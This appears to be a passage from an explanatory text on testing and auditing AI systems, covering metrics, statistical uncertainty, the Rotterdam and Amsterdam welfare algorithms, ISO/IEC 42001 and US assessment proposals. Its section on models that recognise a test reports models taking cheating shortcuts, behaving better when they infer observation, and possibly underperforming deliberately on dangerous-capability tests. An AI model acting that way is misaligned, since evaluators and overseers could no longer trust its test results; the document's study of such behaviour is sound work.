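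Severe harms are often too rare to appear in the test set. If one wrong flag in 1,000 led to an eviction, the office could expect about two evictions a year, but probably none of the 180 wrong flags in the test would lead to one. The test would not record evictions anyway, so the office would have to learn about them from complaints, advice centres or follow-up interviews.

### Deciding what is acceptable

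An acceptance limit is the worst result an organisation will tolerate. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that some limits are the same everywhere, such as a normal blood sugar level, while others depend on circumstances, as a safe driving speed depends on the road. US law limits how much electricity a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year. Few AI metrics have such limits, so organisations must mostly set their own. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest, for example, that a business could accept a weaker fraud model where fraud costs it less.

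Limits are easier to judge as numbers of people than as percentages. The benefits office required recall of at least 55 per cent and a false positive rate of at most 12 per cent. With 2,000 errors and 18,000 error-free applications a year, these limits allow up to 900 missed errors and 2,160 needless checks. If applications doubled, the same percentages would allow twice as many of each, which the managers who approved the original limits might not accept.

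### How much of a result is luck?

A different sample of applications would have given somewhat different results. For a proportion p measured on n cases, testers can express this uncertainty with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In group B, the model found 48 of 80 errors, a recall of 60 per cent:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 80) = 0.60 ± 0.107

The interval runs from about 49 to 71 per cent. If testers repeated the procedure with many new samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true recall.

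| | Errors found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72 of 120 | 60% | 51% to 69% |
| Group B | 48 of 80 | 60% | 49% to 71% |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

The office's claim that the model has the same recall in both groups is therefore weaker than it sounds. The measured difference is zero, but its uncertainty interval extends about 14 percentage points in either direction.

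The overall interval also includes values below the office's limit of 55 per cent. The office should decide before testing whether the measured figure or the lower end of the interval has to meet the limit. Under the second, stricter rule, the office assumes the model falls short until testing shows otherwise, so it needs a larger test. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases. To narrow this one to five points on each side, testers would need about 370 errors, and therefore about 3,700 applications.

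The formula works badly for small samples and for proportions close to 0 or 100 per cent. If a tester finds no faults in 300 cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent. Other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, handle these cases better.

Related cases cause a different problem, because the formula is valid only for independent cases. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in families of four. If a model always got all four questions in a family right or all four wrong, the test would contain only 136 independent results, and the correct interval would be twice as wide as the formula suggests. Counting repeated tries at one question as separate cases can also make the interval too narrow.

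NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80 per cent, but its accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent. A buyer usually cares about similar questions, so a report should state which accuracy it gives.

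A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled. It would be just as narrow if officers had mislabelled a quarter of the applications, or if the test set had leaked into the training data.

### Five properties of a useful metric

Piorkowski and colleagues want a risk metric to be reliable, valid, significant, applicable and monotonic. Common metrics often lack at least one of these properties.

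A reliable metric gives the same value for the same system, whoever measures it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this can be to achieve. It asked 12 language models whether recorded conversations came from tests or from real use. Their AUCs, which measure how well they told the two apart, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. But using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of choosing the best questions for each, could lower a model's AUC by up to 0.08, more than half of that range. The ranking of the 12 models could also change depending on which AI models had taken part in the real conversations.

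Validity means that the metric measures the intended property. Suppose the benefits office measures precision by the share of flags that officers confirm. If busy officers confirm flags without checking, the share measures their trust in the model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes this kind of validity, called construct validity, from ecological validity, which is how closely the test setting resembles real use, and inference validity, which is whether the conclusions follow from the measurements. A result may have one kind and lack another. For example, the recall of 60 per cent measures what it should, but it would not support the conclusion that the model is safe.

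Piorkowski and colleagues call a difference between two scores "significant" when it indicates a meaningful difference in risk. In the robustness example, a retrained model found 124 errors instead of 120. It found 14 that the old model had missed, but missed 10 that the old model had found. McNemar's test gives (14 − 10 − 1)² ÷ 24, or about 0.4, far below the 3.84 needed to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. But in a very large test, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point may be statistically clear and still make no practical difference.

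Applicability means that a metric works for different types of model. Recall works for both a neural network and a simple rule such as "check everyone with more than one employer", so the office can use it to compare the two. Calibration error doesn't work for the rule, because the rule gives no probabilities.

Accuracy is not monotonic, since at the benefits office it fell when the model improved. Some robustness metrics are not monotonic either. Suppose testers measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when a scanner misreads 10 per cent of digits. The original model's accuracy falls from 87 to 75 per cent, a drop of 12 points. An improved model is more accurate on both clean and damaged forms, at 90 and 76 per cent, but its drop is 14 points, so it scores worse on this metric.

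### What an average hides

Managers and customers often want one score for the whole system, but an average can hide a weak area, as with the COMPL-AI scores. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 each for efficacy, robustness, bias and transparency, but 20 for privacy. Its average is 76, the same as that of a model that scores 76 in every area, but the two need very different responses. An office with sensitive health records might reject the first model for its privacy score alone.

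Piorkowski and colleagues want summary scores to take account of context, which usually means giving more weight to what matters most. If privacy counted for 60 per cent of the total and the other areas for 10 per cent each, the score would fall to 48. But the weights are value judgements, even though the score looks like a measurement, and whoever sets them can largely determine the result. Different weights also make scores harder to compare. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts manufacturing defects, for which fairness between people is irrelevant. They regard it as an open question how its summary could remain comparable with, say, a lending model's.

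Reporting the lowest score instead of the average would reveal the 20, but the lowest of many uncertain scores tends to be too low by chance. It is usually better to set a limit for each area and publish every result with its interval. Even then, readers may ignore the intervals. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this to news reports that put one candidate ahead in the polls when the gap is within the margin of error.

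### When one improvement causes another problem

Separate scores also show when developers have improved one property at the expense of another. Researchers have measured several such trade-offs.

Differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. A small group has few records, so the noise added in training obscures more of what the model could have learned from them. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained models to classify gender from photographs of faces. The model trained with differential privacy was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than in a model trained without it.

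Suppose the benefits office trained its model this way, and recall fell from 60 to 58 per cent in group A and from 60 to 48 per cent in group B:

| | Errors per year | Extra errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,200 | 24 |
| Group B | 800 | 96 |
| Both | 2,000 | 120 |

Overall recall would fall by only six points, to 54 per cent, but group B would bear four-fifths of the loss.

The size of this trade-off depends on the method. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took models already trained on other images and used differential privacy only when adapting them to private data. Accuracy was within a few percentage points of the best non-private models, and the gaps between demographic groups in medical images were no larger than without differential privacy. The privacy guarantee did not cover the earlier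 training images, so this approach helps most when those images are not sensitive.

Adversarial training makes a model more robust but can make it easier to tell which records the model was trained on. Training on altered copies of an image can increase that image's influence on the model. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks on models trained with and without such defences. The defences multiplied the attackers' advantage over random guessing by up to 4.5. If random guessing were right 50 per cent of the time and an attack on an ordinary model 53 per cent, an increase that large would make the attack right 63.5 per cent of the time.

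Hayes (2020) found in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* that making a model more robust does not always reduce privacy. An ordinary model may overfit its training data more than a robust one, depending largely on how much data there is. An organisation therefore can't assume that its own model has the trade-off seen in published experiments, and has to measure robustness and privacy before and after robustness training.

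### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in use as it did in the test. The benefits model gives an application the same probability whether a tester or an applicant submits it, but a language model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test, such as an artificial scenario or a request that nobody would make at work. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

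*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. The model may not have acted on that possibility, so the figure does not measure how far the test results were wrong. Li and colleagues found that the 12 models they tested could recognise tests fairly well when asked, but did not measure how often the models do so unprompted. Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming that the models answered honestly.

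*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises how Anthropic used signals inside Mythos 5.2 to look for effects of test awareness on its behaviour during automated audits. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot adjust the audit's findings to account for the effect.

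A more direct method is to change what the model believes about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. In a small experiment in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task on which it could cheat. It took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same explanation barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative. Because such tests are expensive, the experiment tried only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier work, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

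Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may help explain peralice's result, because that prompt mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured.

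Being tested can change a model's behaviour in either direction, so testers cannot simply adjust every score downwards. A model may misidentify the purpose of a test and fail it when it would have passed in real use. It may also behave well because it infers that it is being observed, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Declining was probably more useful than giving a precise score with a warning in a footnote.

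One remedy is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes past conversations with users, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. This makes the test more representative and gives the model fewer signs that the test is artificial. However, past conversations cannot include uses that only become possible with the new model. Organisations can also compare test results with a sample of the system's work after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but harm may already have occurred by then.

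### What Singapore's pilot learned

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested 17 applications that organisations had built on language models. Sixteen were already in use, seven of them by only a limited group of users. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes four choices that each deployer and its tester had to make: which risks mattered, which metrics to use, what data to feed in, and who or what would judge the output.

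Deployers began with risks, not with the metrics that happened to be available. Inaccuracy was a priority for 15 applications, unfair bias for five and security for three. The metrics then followed from the application:

| Application | Main concern | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Ratio of selection rates by sex, race and both combined |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
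| Tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients | Invented or inconsistent content | Rate of false or contradictory statements, and similarity of drafts from the same input |

Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in public-facing applications. Few deployers had enough historical data, so several testers had to create realistic cases. To test an assistant that helps detect money laundering, one tester took 100 ordinary queries and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic. Creating such cases takes effort and judgement, and the results depend on which faults the tester thought to introduce.

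The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence about how organisations test applications, not about how safe those applications were. The participants had volunteered and may have been more careful than most organisations.

Human reviewers and language models were the most common judges of the output, and most applications had both. Language models can judge far more answers than people can, but their mistakes may distort the result. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong. A judging model catches 90 per cent of the wrong answers but also rejects 5 per cent of the right ones:

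- Wrong answers caught: 40 × 0.90 = 36
- Right answers rejected: 960 × 0.05 = 48
- Reported error rate: 84 ÷ 1,000 = 8.4%

The reported rate is more than twice the true rate of 4 per cent. If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts and estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake, the tester can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − share of right answers rejected) ÷ (share of wrong answers caught − share of right answers rejected) = (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 4%

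The correction is only as accurate as the human sample. If the judge rejected 7 per cent of right answers overall but only 5 per cent of those in the sample, the tester would still report an error rate of about 6 per cent.

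## Why governance processes alone can miss technical defects

Suppose the benefits office has an AI policy, a manager responsible for the model, a completed impact assessment and every required signature, but nobody has tested the software. One document states that the software converts all incomes to yearly figures. The programmer who wrote this believes it, but because of the fault in the earlier example, the software multiplies incomes by twelve even when they are already yearly. A reviewer could read the whole file and interview the whole team without learning of the fault.

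The general argument runs as follows:

1. A governance review sees what people have written or said about a system.
2. Some of the system's defects are unknown to those people.
3. Such defects show only in the data, the code or the system's behaviour.
4. Therefore, a review that neither performs tests nor requires them can pass a defective system.

The conclusion is only that a defective system can pass a governance review, which leaves open how often this happens. How reassuring a pass is depends on how many defects the review catches. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 10 of 100 systems have a serious defect.

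| | Paper review | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| Defective systems stopped (of 10) | 2 | 7 |
| Sound systems stopped by mistake (of 90) | 0 | 5 |
| Systems passed | 98 | 88 |
| Defective share of those passed | 8.2% | 3.4% |

A buyer would expect 10 per cent of the systems to be defective before any review, and still 8.2 per cent of those that pass the paper review.

### Are the premises true?

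Almost by definition, a governance review covers only what people write or say, because a reviewer who runs the code is already testing. But a reviewer may still notice problems in the documents that their writers missed, such as a likely proxy for ethnicity in a list of a model's inputs.

There is good evidence that people are often unaware of defects in their own systems. Dutch probation officers used a risk tool with swapped formulas for seven years, and the developers of a privacy method published code that broke the method's privacy guarantee. Researchers predicting civil wars did not report the data leakage in their papers, presumably because they did not know about it.

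The word "only" in the third premise is too strong. People outside the organisation may notice a defect first, as when Arkansas claimants lost hours of home care and went to court. Someone reading a design document could also have asked whether the cost of a patient's care is a good measure of need. But the argument needs only some defects to stay hidden from readers and complainants. One example is the wrong weight in the probation tool's formula, which no defendant could have worked out from a risk category.

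### Rotterdam: a bias test that nobody ran

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to choose some of them for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the trained model and the training data. The city had refused to release the training data, but later accidentally included it in a file of charts.

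The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1. Each tree applied up to nine checks to a person's data and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes. Small errors could lead to cuts, large repayments or the loss of benefits.

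The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. Among people the city investigated at random, about 21 per cent had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If "accurate" means precision, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have broken a rule.

Simple counts would expose faults in the training data. About half of the people in it had a fraud label, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample. A representative dataset of that size would have contained about 880 people under 27, but this one had 52. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

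Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth of scores. The city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Staff could still have truthfully told a reviewer that the project had a bias test.

Lighthouse Reports ran such tests in two ways. It compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as parents and non-parents. It also scored copies of the dataset in which everyone had the same value for one characteristic, such as one copy with only men and one with only women.

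| Comparison | How many times as likely to exceed the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|
| Women and men, all else equal | 1.25 |
| Poor and good Dutch, all else equal | 2.2 |
| People with and without financial problems, real groups | More than 2 |
| A migrant mother and a single Dutch man, constructed profiles | More than 5 |

The two methods can give quite different answers. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but making everyone the parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from things that go along with parenthood, such as a past relationship.

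None of these figures is an error rate, because Lighthouse Reports did not have the fraud labels and could not tell whether the groups flagged more often also broke more rules. It also ran the tests on unrepresentative training data, and some of the profiles it constructed were unlike any real person. Tests on a synthetic dataset gave mostly similar results, and Rotterdam accepted the overall finding of bias.

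How well the Rotterdam case supports the argument depends on how the city assessed the model internally. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It also said that it changed the variables four times and suspended the model in 2021 because internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the assessments relied on reasoning about the variables rather than counting flags. Reading the list of variables was useful, since Rotterdam's Court of Audit named fluency in Dutch as an input that could cause unwanted discrimination. Governance may have stopped the model, but only after four years of use.

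### Amsterdam: a tested model that failed in use

Amsterdam knew of these scandals and tried to avoid another. In 2019, it began to design Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Much of the preparation for Amsterdam's welfare algorithm was governance. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and other variables but opposed the project and, in March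 2022, asked the city to stop it. The council called the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam chose an explainable type of model with 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

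For fairness, the city compared the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The original model gave these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
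| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged (17.7 ÷ 13.7), but flags were more often correct for them than for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Because these rates differed, the two measures were bound to conflict, as they did for COMPAS.

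The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. When the city found that the model was biased against migrants, it reweighted the training cases. Among applicants who warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for applicants who needed no investigation. This almost removed the gap between the two groups on the test data.

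The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The groups that bore more of the mistakes changed:

| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, test | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, test | Western and non-Western almost equal | Men |
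| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than intended, and its flags were correct barely more often than the caseworkers'. In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The model probably triggered the extra investigations because its threshold was too low. The training data contained far more investigation-worthy cases than the real applications did, so the scores were too high. Raising the threshold could have fixed the problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The women's rate would be about 22 per cent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15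 per cent of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

Parents had already been more likely than non-parents to be wrongly flagged, and the correction, which reweighted the data by nationality, widened that gap. The city's bias analysis had not covered parenthood.

The official bodies approved the system without finding these faults, which supports the argument that governance processes alone can miss technical defects. But the city's own tests before the pilot did not predict the faults either, so Amsterdam's experience also shows the risk of relying on one round of testing. The Participation Council had objected before the first test results arrived. It could not have known that the model would flag too many women, but it asked whether the city should score applicants at all, a question that testing could not answer.

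Documentation can also become outdated. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. These claims reflect what the city expected before the pilot, and the entry does not give the pilot's results.

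After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who were also biased. The city's own analysis had found that their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. A former data scientist on the project objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, said nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

### Doesn't good governance already require testing?

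Defenders of governance can reply that the argument applies to a poor version of governance. NIST's framework includes measurement, and the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to test them against thresholds chosen in advance, so an organisation that follows either properly does not rely on documentation alone.

This reply is correct, and it limits the argument to reviews that stop at documents and interviews. But Rotterdam had a test in its code that no rule required anyone to run. A useful requirement therefore specifies which test to run, on what data, by what date and with what limit, and who must act on a bad result. "The team tests for bias" describes only the team, so the reviewer also needs to see output about the model that somebody else can check, such as "women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged".

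Governance reviews can also identify problems that tests cannot. A benefits model may be accurate, robust and private but still serve a purpose that the law forbids. No metric would show that the benefits office had promised applicants it would use their data only for payments. Testing should therefore supplement governance rather than replace it.

Tests miss defects too. The Dutch inspectors could try all 2.9 million combinations of inputs for the probation tool because it had only thirteen inputs. If each of Rotterdam's 315 inputs had just two possible values, there would be about 7 × 10⁹⁴ combinations, so testers must take samples. Conditions may also change after a test, as they may have done in Amsterdam. A passed test is therefore not proof, but it is still better evidence than a document, because a tester can state how many cases it covered and repeat it later. Amsterdam's live pilot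 was itself a test, and it corrected the result of the earlier one.

Organisations can also choose tests that make their systems look good. If Amsterdam had wanted to defend its original model, it could have published only the share of flags that were wrong, which was lower for non-Dutch applicants. Setting metrics in advance makes this harder, but it will not reveal problems for a group that nobody thought to include, such as parents. Testing by outsiders who choose their own tests is a better safeguard. Lighthouse Reports found the problem for parents this way.

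### Auditing only outcomes or only processes

Two existing laws require different kinds of audit, and each kind misses something. New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare how often hiring tools select people from different groups. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The audit checks whether the company meets its duties on matters such as risk assessment, transparency and crisis protocols. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls the first an outcome audit and the second a governance audit.

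An audit that checks only outcomes can miss an unlawful method. Suppose a hiring tool would shortlist 240 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, and the employer adds points to the women's scores until the tool shortlists 240 of them as well. The selection rates are now equal, so the audit finds no problem. But the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores on the basis of sex or race. To find the adjustment, an auditor would have to read the code or ask how the scores were calculated.

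A process audit can fail to detect that a safeguard does not work. Suppose a platform promises that moderators will review every report of hate speech within a day, and the auditor confirms from training records and logs that they do. If users report only 30 per cent of the hate speech on the platform, the moderators never see the other 70 per cent, even though the process runs as described. The auditor could discover this by taking a random sample of posts and counting how many of those containing hate speech had been reported.

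The contrast between the two kinds of audit is slightly too neat. The European Commission's rules for DSA audits, published in October 2023, say auditors may test algorithmic systems as well as review documents. How much testing they do depends partly on the auditor. The article sensibly recommends combining both kinds of audit, though this also suits companies that sell audits, such as Holistic AI, which is credited with one of the article's diagrams.

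### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Organisations increasingly show customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. For example, the organisation must assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, carry out internal audits and correct the shortcomings it finds.

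Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. They first check whether an organisation's documents meet the standard, then visit or interview the organisation to see whether people follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter checks in between. Each has a stated scope, which may cover only one product or department.

The certificate means that the certification body judged the management system to meet the standard, within this scope and at the time of the audit. The body did not certify that any particular model is accurate, fair or secure, and the standard sets no minimum for any of these.

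The standard's list of controls includes verifying and validating AI systems, so an auditor may ask the benefits office for its test plan and a sample of results. The office produces both, and the model meets the plan's overall limit on false positives. The office could therefore be certified even though the model would exceed that limit if tested on group B alone. An organisation may also leave out controls if it justifies the decision.

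A certificate is still useful to a buyer as evidence that someone at the supplier is responsible for handling problems and that the supplier keeps records, which make later testing easier. But a buyer who wants to know how a model performs has to ask for the test results or test the model.

### Who tests, and with what access?

An organisation's own staff know its system best, but they may be less willing than outsiders to look for faults. Outside testers often have too little access to find them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that testers who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss failures and can rarely identify the causes of those they find. With access to a model's parameters and internal calculations, testers can search for attacks more efficiently and retrain a copy to check for abilities that safety training has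 hidden but not removed. Documentation, training data and internal test results help them decide where to look.

Developers worry that such access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues respond that testers can work through a restricted interface, on computers at the developer's premises, or under a contract with penalties. These measures reduce the risk of leaks but give the developer more control over the testing.

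Amsterdam tried a similar compromise. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, the city ran them, and Lighthouse Reports received only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement, as far as the organisation knew. The tests covered eight demographic groups, three datasets, and the model before and after correction. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the results largely matched internal reports.

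Even an assessor with good access can leave readers with the wrong impression. Suppose an assessor agrees with a developer that a language model poses little risk, but only because the model cannot yet do much harm. If the developer publishes only the verdict, readers may credit the developer's safeguards. This matters because a verdict based on limited abilities no longer holds once the model improves.

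### Proposals for independent assessment in the United States

In September 2026, six large US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to hire outside assessors. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

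The agreement leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could assess controls it had helped design, or accept a scope that excluded the main risks and still issue a favourable report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that developers choose their own assessors. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers to get hired again.

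Other proposals seek independence in different ways. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft act would have CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards, license "independent verification organisations". A bill before the New York State Legislature would let regulators bar a verifier's employees from working for a developer for some time after they leave the verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five leading developers.

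Under the New York bill, assessors would check whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks, and regulators would set the level of access. If a framework contained only weak tests, a developer could comply fully and still have an unsafe model. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, defines such a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, so the framework's value would also depend on what developers wrote down. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verifiers should instead use their own tools to examine the models, and interprets the Great American AI Act as requiring this.

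The proposals also differ on what happens after a bad result. Those in Fathom's comparison range from Anthropic's, which would let the government block or deter a release, to OpenAI's, which would give the government only an advisory role. The Great American AI Act would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. In the framework examined by the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. An understaffed agency could then leave a serious defect undiscovered even though the law required a test.

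Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan to give some legal immunity to companies that prove they meet safety standards. If the tests were weak, injured people could lose part of their right to sue in return for very little protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. The center's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

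Many commentators on AI auditing would gain from more of it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal also recommends third-party oversight, and in *Verifying The Stack* (2026) it asks readers to take its interest into account. Fathom, a nonprofit, campaigns for verification organisations and has promoted the immunity plan to state lawmakers. Developers have interests too, since an audit they can pass may suit them better than stricter rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports one such endorsement. These interests are a reason to check the claims. Some are easy to check, since anyone can read the White House agreement and see whether it defines independence. It is harder to verify that paid auditors would find the serious defects, because that would require a record of what they found and missed.

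Several of the bills may change or fail. In June, two California lawmakers announced that they would amend their separate bills on third-party assessment to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate has approved a rule that would require independent evaluators to check the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill omits it. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).
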